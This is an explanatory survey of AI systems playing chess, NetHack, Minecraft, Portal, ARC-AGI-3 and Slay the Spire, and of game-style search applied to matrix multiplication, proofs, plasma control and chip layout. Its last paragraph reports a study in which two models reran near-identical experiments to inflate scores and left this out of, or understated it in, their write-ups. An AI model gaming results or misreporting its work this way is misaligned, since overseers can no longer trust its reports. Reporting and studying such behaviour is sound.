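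These explanations do not cover every difference. Bhaskar and colleagues' rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to the leaderboard's, but their rating for GPT-5.6 Sol is 484 points higher. A difference between the two rating scales should have affected both models, so the cause is more likely the prompt, the treatment of illegal moves or the small number of games. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that another benchmark, ChessBench, rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1149. That post is a summary written by Claude, so it is weak evidence, but a gap of a thousand points is a reason not to rely on any single rating.

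The leaderboard has no result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 in over-the-board chess by the leaderboard's estimate, roughly 750 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak. That is a very large improvement since 2025, but still far below the level of a chess engine.

### Queen: a chess network joined to a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues' program, Queen, plays chess and explains its moves in words. It is rated 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating on the same Lichess scale, and has only about 4 billion parameters. Queen combines a Leela network, which reads the position, with SmolLM3, a small language model that had little or no special training in chess. Extra layers pass the Leela network's activations to the language model as it writes.

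To teach the language model what those numbers meant, the team first trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which piece is on a square or which moves it can make. Later questions were about the position after up to eight further moves. By the end, the model answered 96 per cent of the hardest type correctly. Training on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol then brought it to a rating of 1782.

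The rest of the improvement came from seven rounds of a cycle that resembles AlphaZero's:

1. The model analyses a position and suggests three moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst one.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the cycle starts again from that position.
3. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
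4. The team discards the new explanation if its main line is worse than the model's original one, and trains the model on the rest.

The third step applies minimax in words. If the opponent's prospects after the three moves are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68, the explanation has to recommend the first move and give reasons for rejecting the others. Training on the result teaches the model to reach the same conclusion without analysing the three positions separately.

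The model's rating after each round was 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each figure is uncertain because it is based on few games, only 32 in the final evaluation. Stockfish supplied moves, corrected evaluations and filtered out errors, so the model did not improve by itself.

Queen is better at choosing moves than at explaining them. On 1,000 puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 92 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then graded both models' explanations on how accurately they used chess ideas, such as whether a supposed fork attacked two pieces. Queen scored 2.8 out of 5 and Sol scored 3.6. Sol may have favoured its own style. Even so, a learner could get a good move from Queen along with a wrong reason for it.

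### Where Queen's chess skill comes from

To test how much Queen depends on Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version given a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's numbers. It lost all 32 games, which makes its rating of 514 imprecise. The team ran this test before the seven rounds of improvement, so the right comparison is with 1782, not 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as what remains of Queen without its engine.

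A version that kept Leela but skipped the training questions also got 514. It avoided a serious mistake on the first move in only 1 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 74 per cent for the model that had both Leela and the questions. The language model therefore could not use Leela's knowledge without first training on the questions.

Most of Queen's chess skill appears to come from Leela. Novaknown gives the Leela network's own rating as 2987, so Leela alone would easily beat Queen. The seven rounds of training adjusted the language model and the connecting layers, and probably helped Queen use more of what Leela had already learned.

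Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54 per cent of 1,000 positions that had at least five good moves. This shows some independence from Leela but not greater skill, because the team had picked positions in which several moves were almost equally good.

Queen depends on Leela, but not all language models need a chess network to play chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 2200 in the same tests by reasoning in text, though it is far larger than Queen and still scored about 500 points lower.

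## NetHack, Minecraft, Pokémon and unfamiliar games

Unlike chess and poker, NetHack and Minecraft take thousands of actions to finish, and the main obstacle is the game world rather than an opponent. In NetHack, the player descends through a dungeon to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, carries it back to the top, crosses several more worlds and offers it at an altar. In Minecraft, the player starts with nothing in a wilderness and has to gather materials, make tools and find the Ender Dragon before fighting it.

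### Why self-play and search struggled

A Go program can learn from its first game of self-play, because one side wins even if both play at random. A program playing Minecraft at random never defeats the dragon, so it never gets a win to learn from, however many games it plays. Faldor and colleagues divide the route to the dragon into thirteen steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. If random play completed each step one time in ten, only one game in ten trillion would end in a win. Researchers call a reward this rare "sparse".

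Longer games also give players more chances to make a decisive mistake. Suppose a game requires 1,000 correct decisions in a row. A player who gets 99 per cent of decisions right will win about one game in 23,000, while one who gets 99.9 per cent right will win more than one in three. NetHack resembles this game because death is permanent and a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps.

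Search is harder to use in NetHack than in chess because a program can't try a move, look at the consequences and take it back, as a chess engine can. NetHack also generates a new dungeon for each game and hides most of it, so a program can't memorise a route or calculate one in advance.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can still make progress if the game runs fast enough and rewards smaller achievements. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a network from scratch on Craftax, a simplified game that borrows from Minecraft and NetHack. The network reached 71 per cent of the maximum score after 20 billion steps, which would take a person about 63 years at ten steps a second.

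### Progress before 2026

No program in the 2021 NetHack Challenge came close to winning the game, and hand-written bots outscored neural networks. Researchers long treated obtaining diamonds in Minecraft as a milestone. Video PreTraining (2022) learned from online videos to play with a keyboard and mouse, and made diamond tools. DreamerV3 (2023) used reinforcement learning to collect diamonds without any human examples. Voyager (2023) took the approach that later succeeded, in which a language model wrote programs to control the player and added the ones that worked to a library.

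Pokémon became a popular test of language models in 2025, partly because viewers could watch the runs live. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days stuck in one cave in Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May, but its first complete run took about 800 hours, while a person typically needs 25 to 30. In August, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red with about a third as many actions as o3 had needed, and by the end of the year Gemini 3 Pro had finished the longer Pokémon Crystal. The runs tested planning and memory much more than vision or speed, because the games wait for input at nearly every point and the harnesses for the successful runs supplied information from the game's memory as well as screenshots.

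The table gives the conditions of the main results from autumn 2026.

| Game | What the model received | Did the game wait? | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Terminal text with some added structure | Yes | A harness it wrote itself, notes in files, the game's source code |
| Minecraft | Text output from its own programs | No | A library for basic actions and finding paths, shared notes |
| Portal | The full 3D game, not a text version | Yes, a tool froze it | Tools for pausing and pressing buttons, but no walkthrough |
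| ARC-AGI-3 | A grid of coloured cells after each action | Yes | Its own notes or, in a second harness, its earlier reasoning |

### NetHack: one life or many

In January 2026 Kenny, a programmer, built a NetHack harness by hand and watched several language models struggle with it. He thought a win would depend on carefully designing what the model saw. In September he let GPT-6 Astra write the harness, without writing or reading any of the code himself. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, playing a dwarven Valkyrie, after 37,140 game turns.

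Astra's harness let it send actions in batches, handed tedious jobs to helper programs, and kept notes in files instead of one long conversation. These features dealt with a weakness Kenny had noticed in earlier models, which could explain a monster or an item well but then fail to use that knowledge during play. Both the model and the harness had changed since January, so the runs do not show which mattered more.

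Astra could also consult NetHack's source code, so it did not have to discover the rules by playing. This does not make the win illegitimate, because human enthusiasts read the code too, and Ryan and colleagues describe doing so as practically a rite of passage. Astra won one of three attempts, which is too few to estimate its win rate.

Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, built a system that beats NetHack by a very different method. Within five minutes, it finds a way to win on nearly 80 per cent of seeds, the numbers that determine a game's random events. The median time for the seeds it solves is under two minutes.

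The system runs NetHack in an environment where the same inputs always produce the same result, so it can return to an earlier moment and try something else, which an ordinary player cannot do. A person or a language model describes part of a strategy, and search fills in the rest. The character's death barely sets the search back, because it can abandon that branch and continue from another.

Astra had to win a game it could not replay, so its achievement is closer to that of a human player. Antithesis only has to find one winning sequence among many attempts at the same game, but it does so quickly and with any type of character. Ryan and colleagues regard the earlier wins by bots and language models, including Astra's, as narrow wins that depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. In 2019, one of those bots predicted the output of NetHack's random number generator and manipulated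 the results, but the developers quickly closed the loophole.

### Minecraft: 605 deaths and a dragon

The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat Minecraft each played by writing short programs, such as one to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library, carried out the instructions. The agents never saw the screen, but the library returned text about the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings. Mineflayer can make a player walk, dig, craft and attack, but it contains no strategy for the game.

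The world kept running while the agents thought. Each player was running a program only about 40 per cent of the time. It stood idle for the rest while its agent read the results and wrote the next program. The agents' instructions gave the goal and general advice, such as checking results and recording lessons, but did not include roles or a plan. Ten minutes into the run, one agent used the game's chat to propose a division of labour. Another replied with a different plan, and the team soon settled into roles.

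The team needed pearls from Endermen, tall monsters that teleport towards a player who looks at them. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and attacked from inside. They then had to find the underground portal that leads to the dragon. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards this portal when thrown, so one agent threw two from different places, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The estimated location was 1.3 km from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room.

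The team opened the portal after about 13 hours, but needed 14 more to defeat the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring its health. Guides to Minecraft explain this, so the fact was probably in the model's training data, but as in NetHack, the model did not use it at first. Nearly eight hours passed before an agent pointed out what the crystals did and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

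The agents died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes across the team. Minecraft players come back to life after dying and can often recover the items they dropped. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, and a teammate collected them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. Death is permanent in NetHack and would have ended such a game almost at once, so the Minecraft run is evidence of persistence and recovery more than of careful play.

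Up to the win, the players used 2,783 programs and about 24,000 calls to the model. This cost about $520 at the model's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The result comes from a single run on Easy difficulty. The agents also read the dragon's internal state, which an ordinary player cannot see, including a number for its current phase of behaviour. They could search the web, but Faldor and colleagues found no sign in the programs, the chat or the monitoring report that the agents had done so for the game.

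The median human player takes 45 hours to finish Minecraft. The team of four took about 27 hours, or 109 player-hours in total. The human record in a random world is under seven minutes.

According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but it spent hours growing potatoes after a Creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up.

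### Portal and World of Warcraft

In Portal, the player solves 3D puzzles by creating pairs of linked doorways. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the whole game without a walkthrough. Notebookcheck reports that the game paused while Astra worked out its next moves and ran in real time while it carried them out. The run took 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that it would have cost $571.18 at normal prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

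Freezing the game removes the need to react quickly, but the model still has to work out where to go and how to time its movements. It is hard to tell how much of the puzzle-solving was new, because Portal came out in 2007 and Astra may have learned some of the many published solutions in training, even though nobody supplied a walkthrough.

A harness can also replace vision altogether. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) describes a run in which Astra read the data passing between the game and a private server, along with files of quest information. It cleared the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. A human player has to find enemies on the screen and work out where a quest leads, whereas Astra could read much of this information directly.

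### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Astra could have read about NetHack, Minecraft and Portal before it played them. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, consists of small, turn-based games made for the test, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a set of unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The table shows the score and cost of each test at different levels of reasoning effort.

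| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands, Standard | Cost in thousands, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |

Changing the harness affected scores more than any change in the reasoning setting. The lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above the highest with the Standard harness. Most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had worked out, rather than from being unable to work it out. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting because the model repeated less work.

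ARC Prize thinks a future system with human-like general intelligence should succeed with the Standard harness, but it will report scores for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

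With the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public playing the games for the first time, not from expert puzzle-solvers. Each median includes only the people who completed that level, so weak players who gave up did not make the target easier. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models solved.

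Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game. In one, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each command identifies a coloured mechanism and the second gives its new length. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, it could also run code. For a maze with guards, it built what was in effect a small game engine, with one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened. These runs measure the model and its tools together, whereas ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad.

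The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have a definite goal, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation. Games with chance or a longer delay between a decision and its consequences are harder to learn this way.

Other tests limit outside help more strictly. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) uses 25 text adventures from the 1980s, some of which take people over 30 hours, and doesn't allow external tools. Such tests can measure what a model does by itself, unlike the NetHack and Minecraft runs, where it may build whatever it needs.

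### Slay the Spire at its hardest

In Slay the Spire, a player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards and adding to the deck between fights. Losing one fight ends the run. Each card the player adds has to help in the next fight without weakening the deck for the final one. Chance affects which cards and enemies appear.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best language models went from struggling to win Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty to winning over 90 per cent of runs. At the hardest setting, they win at most 20 per cent, according to Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*.

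Excessive caution may be part of the problem. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a test of models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 on Slay the Spire's top difficulty. The models struggled most in the later stages and died because they had played too safely. This fits the game's design, where difficult optional fights give rewards that a deck needs later. A player who avoids those fights may survive the early stages comfortably and then lose to a boss.

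Specialised programs do much better. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that played 100 games with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty and won 90, including the optional final boss. It learned by AlphaZero's method, playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer, or more than five a second. During the test games it examined up to 262,000 positions per move, without access to the seed or the state of the random number generator.

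AlphaDefect, a research program, wins 80 per cent of its games at Ascension 10, a high difficulty level in Slay the Spire 2, according to Kaneko's *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* (2026). Search and self-play can therefore handle a long game with many random events, provided that someone can write a fast simulator and the program can practise on it millions of times. Language models need no such preparation, but that advantage is not yet enough at the hardest setting.

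### Learning from a few games

People also improve after a few dozen games, without needing millions. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether language models could improve this way at Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. They could keep notes, and only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted towards the score.

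GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement, and all three remained far below an expert human player, who achieved 20 of 21 objectives. The main cause was fatigue, the game's version of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left.

| Player | Average fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
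| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles around them. They also experimented too little. Every model spent at least half its practice games on just one of the 32 basic types of starting deck, even though the strongest deck may be worth twice as many points as the weakest. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch AI later found a larger effect with more detailed instructions.

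This seems to contradict ARC-AGI-3, where Astra quickly mastered games it had never seen. The models in Epoch AI's test were older, so some of the difference may be due to progress between July and the autumn. Feedback is also clearer in ARC-AGI-3, where a failed action usually shows at once that an idea was wrong. In Earthborne Rangers, a poor deck may lead to a low score only hours later, after bad luck and tactical mistakes have also affected the result. The expert figure comes from one person, so the test does not show how quickly people typically learn the game.

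### Human opponents and real time

KradleBench tests fighting people in Minecraft, which also remains hard for language models. One reason may be that they react slowly. In the Argon run, the agents were idle for about 60 per cent of the time, and their median program ran for over half a minute. They could study the dragon's fixed patterns between deaths, but a human opponent can attack while they are idle and change tactics as soon as a program becomes predictable.

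No general-purpose language model in these tests finished a long game by watching the screen and pressing keys while the game kept running. The winning runs in NetHack and Minecraft relied on text, and Portal paused while Astra was thinking. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, plays many 3D games from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, but it learned to do so from large amounts of gameplay.

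## From games to mathematics, science and engineering

Go suits a learning program unusually well because it has six convenient properties:

- The rules are complete and known.
- A program can simulate any move exactly and then take it back.
- The result of a game is clear and costs almost nothing to compute.
- A program can practise as much as its computers allow.
- Every move comes from a short, fixed list.
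- In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty.

Most problems outside games lack several of these properties. Researchers who apply game methods to mathematics and engineering have to find a substitute for each missing one, and their results depend heavily on how good the substitutes are.

### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

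Much of the computation in neural networks is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs seven, but more additions. A program can divide large matrices into blocks and use the same method on the blocks, then on smaller blocks within those, so the proportion of multiplications saved grows with the size of the matrices.

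*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices into a one-player game for DeepMind's program AlphaTensor.

- The state is a 4 × 4 × 4 table with a cell for every combination of an a, a b and a c. A cell starts at 1 if that a times that b is part of that c, and at 0 otherwise. For example, c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, so two of the cells for c₁ hold a 1. The whole table has eight.
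- A move is one multiplication. The player chooses which a's to combine, which b's to combine, and which c's receive the product. The program then subtracts the effect of this multiplication from the table.
- The game ends when every cell is 0. The moves then form a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size.
- Each move earns a reward of −1, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. A player who reaches the move limit also pays a penalty, based on how many more moves the remaining table might need.

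The obvious strategy starts by multiplying a₁ by b₁ and putting the result in c₁, which changes one cell from 1 to 0. Eight such moves finish the game with a score of −8. Strassen's method can start with (a₁ + a₄) × (b₁ + b₄), with the result going into both c₁ and c₄. This clears two cells but changes six others from 0 to −1, so the number of non-zero cells rises from eight to 12. Six more well-chosen moves clear them all, for a score of −7. A player has to look ahead to see the point of the first move, as with a sacrifice in chess.

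AlphaTensor learns the game by AlphaZero's method, using a network to guide a tree search and then training the network on the results. The game has exact rules and a result that is quick to check, but it has no opponent, and most of the interesting cases have over a trillion possible moves. The network therefore proposes a sample of moves, and the search considers only those. In place of an opponent, the team gave AlphaTensor 5 million practice tables with known solutions, which are easy to produce by choosing the moves first and working out which table they clear. The team also restated each real problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since solving any one of them is enough.

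The table shows the number of multiplications in the best known methods. Arithmetic modulo 2 keeps track only of whether numbers are odd or even.

| Matrices | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Best since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5, ordinary arithmetic | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 |

Going from 49 to 47 multiplications reduces the total by 22 per cent when a program multiplies 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, because it applies the method at six levels and the savings compound.

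Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer lowered its 5 × 5 record to 95 without machine learning. Their flip graph search starts from any correct multiplication method and repeatedly rewrites two multiplications that share a factor as two others with the same total effect. Every step produces another correct method, and sometimes a multiplication becomes zero and disappears. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, take more than a billion such steps a second on one graphics processor. They lowered the modulo-2 record for 7 × 7 matrices from 248 to 245, and their search also finds 4 × 4 methods with 47 multiplications. For this problem, moving between correct methods with little computation has worked better than using a trained network, although AlphaTensor was the first to find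 a 4 × 4 method with 47 multiplications.

The number of multiplications also doesn't fully measure speed. Perminov (2026) improved the records for 207 matrix formats in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, and notes that methods found by AI often contain fractions, large integers or complex numbers, which slow down computation. In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to the reward. The resulting methods were faster in practice, but those tuned for one type of chip did less well on another.

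### AlphaDev: sorting short lists

DeepMind used a similar game in AlphaDev (2023) to find faster routines for sorting a few numbers. The state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory, and each move adds one machine instruction. The reward depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and how fast it runs.

It is hard to judge a program quickly and conclusively, because passing some tests does not prove that it always works. But three numbers can come in only a few different orders, so a computer can test a sorting routine on all of them. Measurements of speed are noisy, and for some routines the AlphaDev team counted instructions instead. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five with 42 instead of 46. Its routines were added to a widely used C++ library, where they made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for very short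 lists but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

As with AlphaTensor, others soon improved on the results. Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers later in 2023. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack have since produced competitive routines by systematic enumeration, without machine learning.

### AlphaProof: a proof checker as referee

Experts have to check ordinary mathematical proofs by reading them, which is slow and sometimes unreliable. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero, which uses Lean to check its proofs.

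In AlphaProof, the state consists of the facts available and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that might apply a theorem or split a goal into parts, and AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses. If a goal splits, AlphaProof has to prove every part, so it values the state by the hardest part, much as minimax values a move by the opponent's best reply.

Tactics are text and have no fixed list, so a language model proposes them. Proofs also have no standard starting position like the empty Go board, so AlphaProof needed many problems to train on, and people had written far too few in Lean. The team used a version of Google's Gemini model to turn about a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof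 also trains on variants of the problem, including simpler ones, which give it practice at a suitable difficulty, somewhat as a well-matched opponent does in a game.

The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads, leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
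| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the two programs together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The conditions were easier than the contestants' in some ways, because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution.

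Later systems did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which also uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad and that two other systems each solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam.

### AlphaEvolve: a model proposes, a program scores

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a DeepMind system that scores its attempts automatically and with little computation, as in a game, but lacks most other features of a game. A person writes a program that scores candidate solutions, which are themselves programs. Gemini models receive some of the best candidates so far and write altered versions. The scoring program runs these, and the best ones are added to the pool of candidates. The models' general knowledge of programming replaces the list of moves and the millions of practice games,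 and their weights do not change during the search.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Calling a language model takes longer than testing a candidate solution, so the researchers usually had the model write a program that searches for solutions, gave the program a time limit such as 100 seconds, and scored the best solution it found. A single call could then lead to millions of tests. AlphaEvolve worked best when small improvements to a solution produced small rises in the score, and sometimes did poorly when they did not.

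AlphaEvolve also found the method in the table above for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The method used complex numbers, but *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) soon gave a version of it that uses ordinary fractions instead. Google Cloud credits AlphaEvolve with recovering 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling and cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These are Google's own figures, but the company can easily measure both quantities.

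A later method, TTT-Discover, also trains the language model on the problem during the search. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that TTT-Discover wrote graphics-processor code that ran over 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task judged its strategy similar to the best people's, but better executed.

### Plasma control

A tokamak is a fusion device that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnets. A learning program cannot practise freely on a real one, because experiments are short and expensive and mistakes can damage the machine. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a network in a physics simulator instead. The simulator was inexact, so they varied uncertain physical quantities at random and ended practice runs that reached conditions the simulator could not model well. They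 scored the network on how closely the plasma matched targets for shape, position and current.

The network then controlled the real tokamak in Lausanne without further training. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, which left no time for a tree search. It held the plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. Training in an imperfect simulator can therefore be enough to control a real machine, but the first version was not very precise. In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 per cent in simulation, and experiments on the tokamak supported the result.

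### The dispute over chip layout

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that lays out a computer chip by placing its large components one at a time. Fully assessing a layout's speed and power use takes hours, so they based the program's reward on a quick estimate, calculated mainly from the length and crowding of the wires. They reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and Google used it in designing its TPUs.

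In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on chips that outsiders could examine. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older method that improves a layout through random changes, usually did better. The team also found that the quick estimate predicted the final measurements poorly. Igor Markov, another critic, argued that the data released with the original paper were not enough to check its main claims.

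Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on other chips, although learning from earlier chips was the main idea. They also said the team had used far less computation and stopped training too early. However, Google had itself reported results without this earlier training in the instructions for its public code, because it had not yet released a trained version.

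Repeated use in commercial chips shows that the layouts are good, but not that they beat the best alternatives given equal effort. The critics' comparison can be inspected, but it used a weaker version of the program. A fair test would need a fully trained program, current commercial software and chips that both sides can examine.

### Checkable answers and general-purpose models

Developers now train language models in a similar way. The model reasons through problems whose solutions a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks with tests, and training then makes the successful attempts more probable. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made the approach widely known.

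DeepSeek's version compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but abandoned it, because text offers far more possible continuations than chess and a reliable value network was hard to train. Its model therefore learned from repeated attempts with clear outcomes, as AlphaZero does, but without the tree search.

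Self-play can supply problems of the right difficulty. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model both invents programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. For example, if one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 0.875.

SPIRAL (2025) had copies of a small model play simple games against each other. Training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, raised the model's scores on mathematics tests by 8.6 per cent. Another 2025 study improved a related model's mathematics scores by 21 points with random rewards, so some of the gain from self-play may come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

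### Research proofs in 2026

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reported results from agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

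This agent used methods from game programs. It could call on AlphaProof to fill gaps in a proof. Another model compared unfinished proofs in pairs to give each an Elo rating, and the agent used a formula related to AlphaZero's to choose which to work on next. But a basic agent with only the language model and Lean also solved all nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The game methods therefore made some of these proofs cheaper but were not essential. The comparison covered only problems the stronger agent had already solved, so it does not show how many the basic agent would have solved on its own.

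Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Two of the Erdős problems used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent proved them under one reading, and the team had to correct the statements and run the agent again. The agent also solved a real-number version of a problem from Ben Green's list, when Green had meant complex numbers. It later helped settle the intended version.

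### When the verdict is slow or noisy

AI research is a harder test, because judging an idea can take many hours of computation and the result varies from run to run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which language models had to invent a better way of training language models. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

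Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and with equal training time its legitimate part achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO did better but still did not match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

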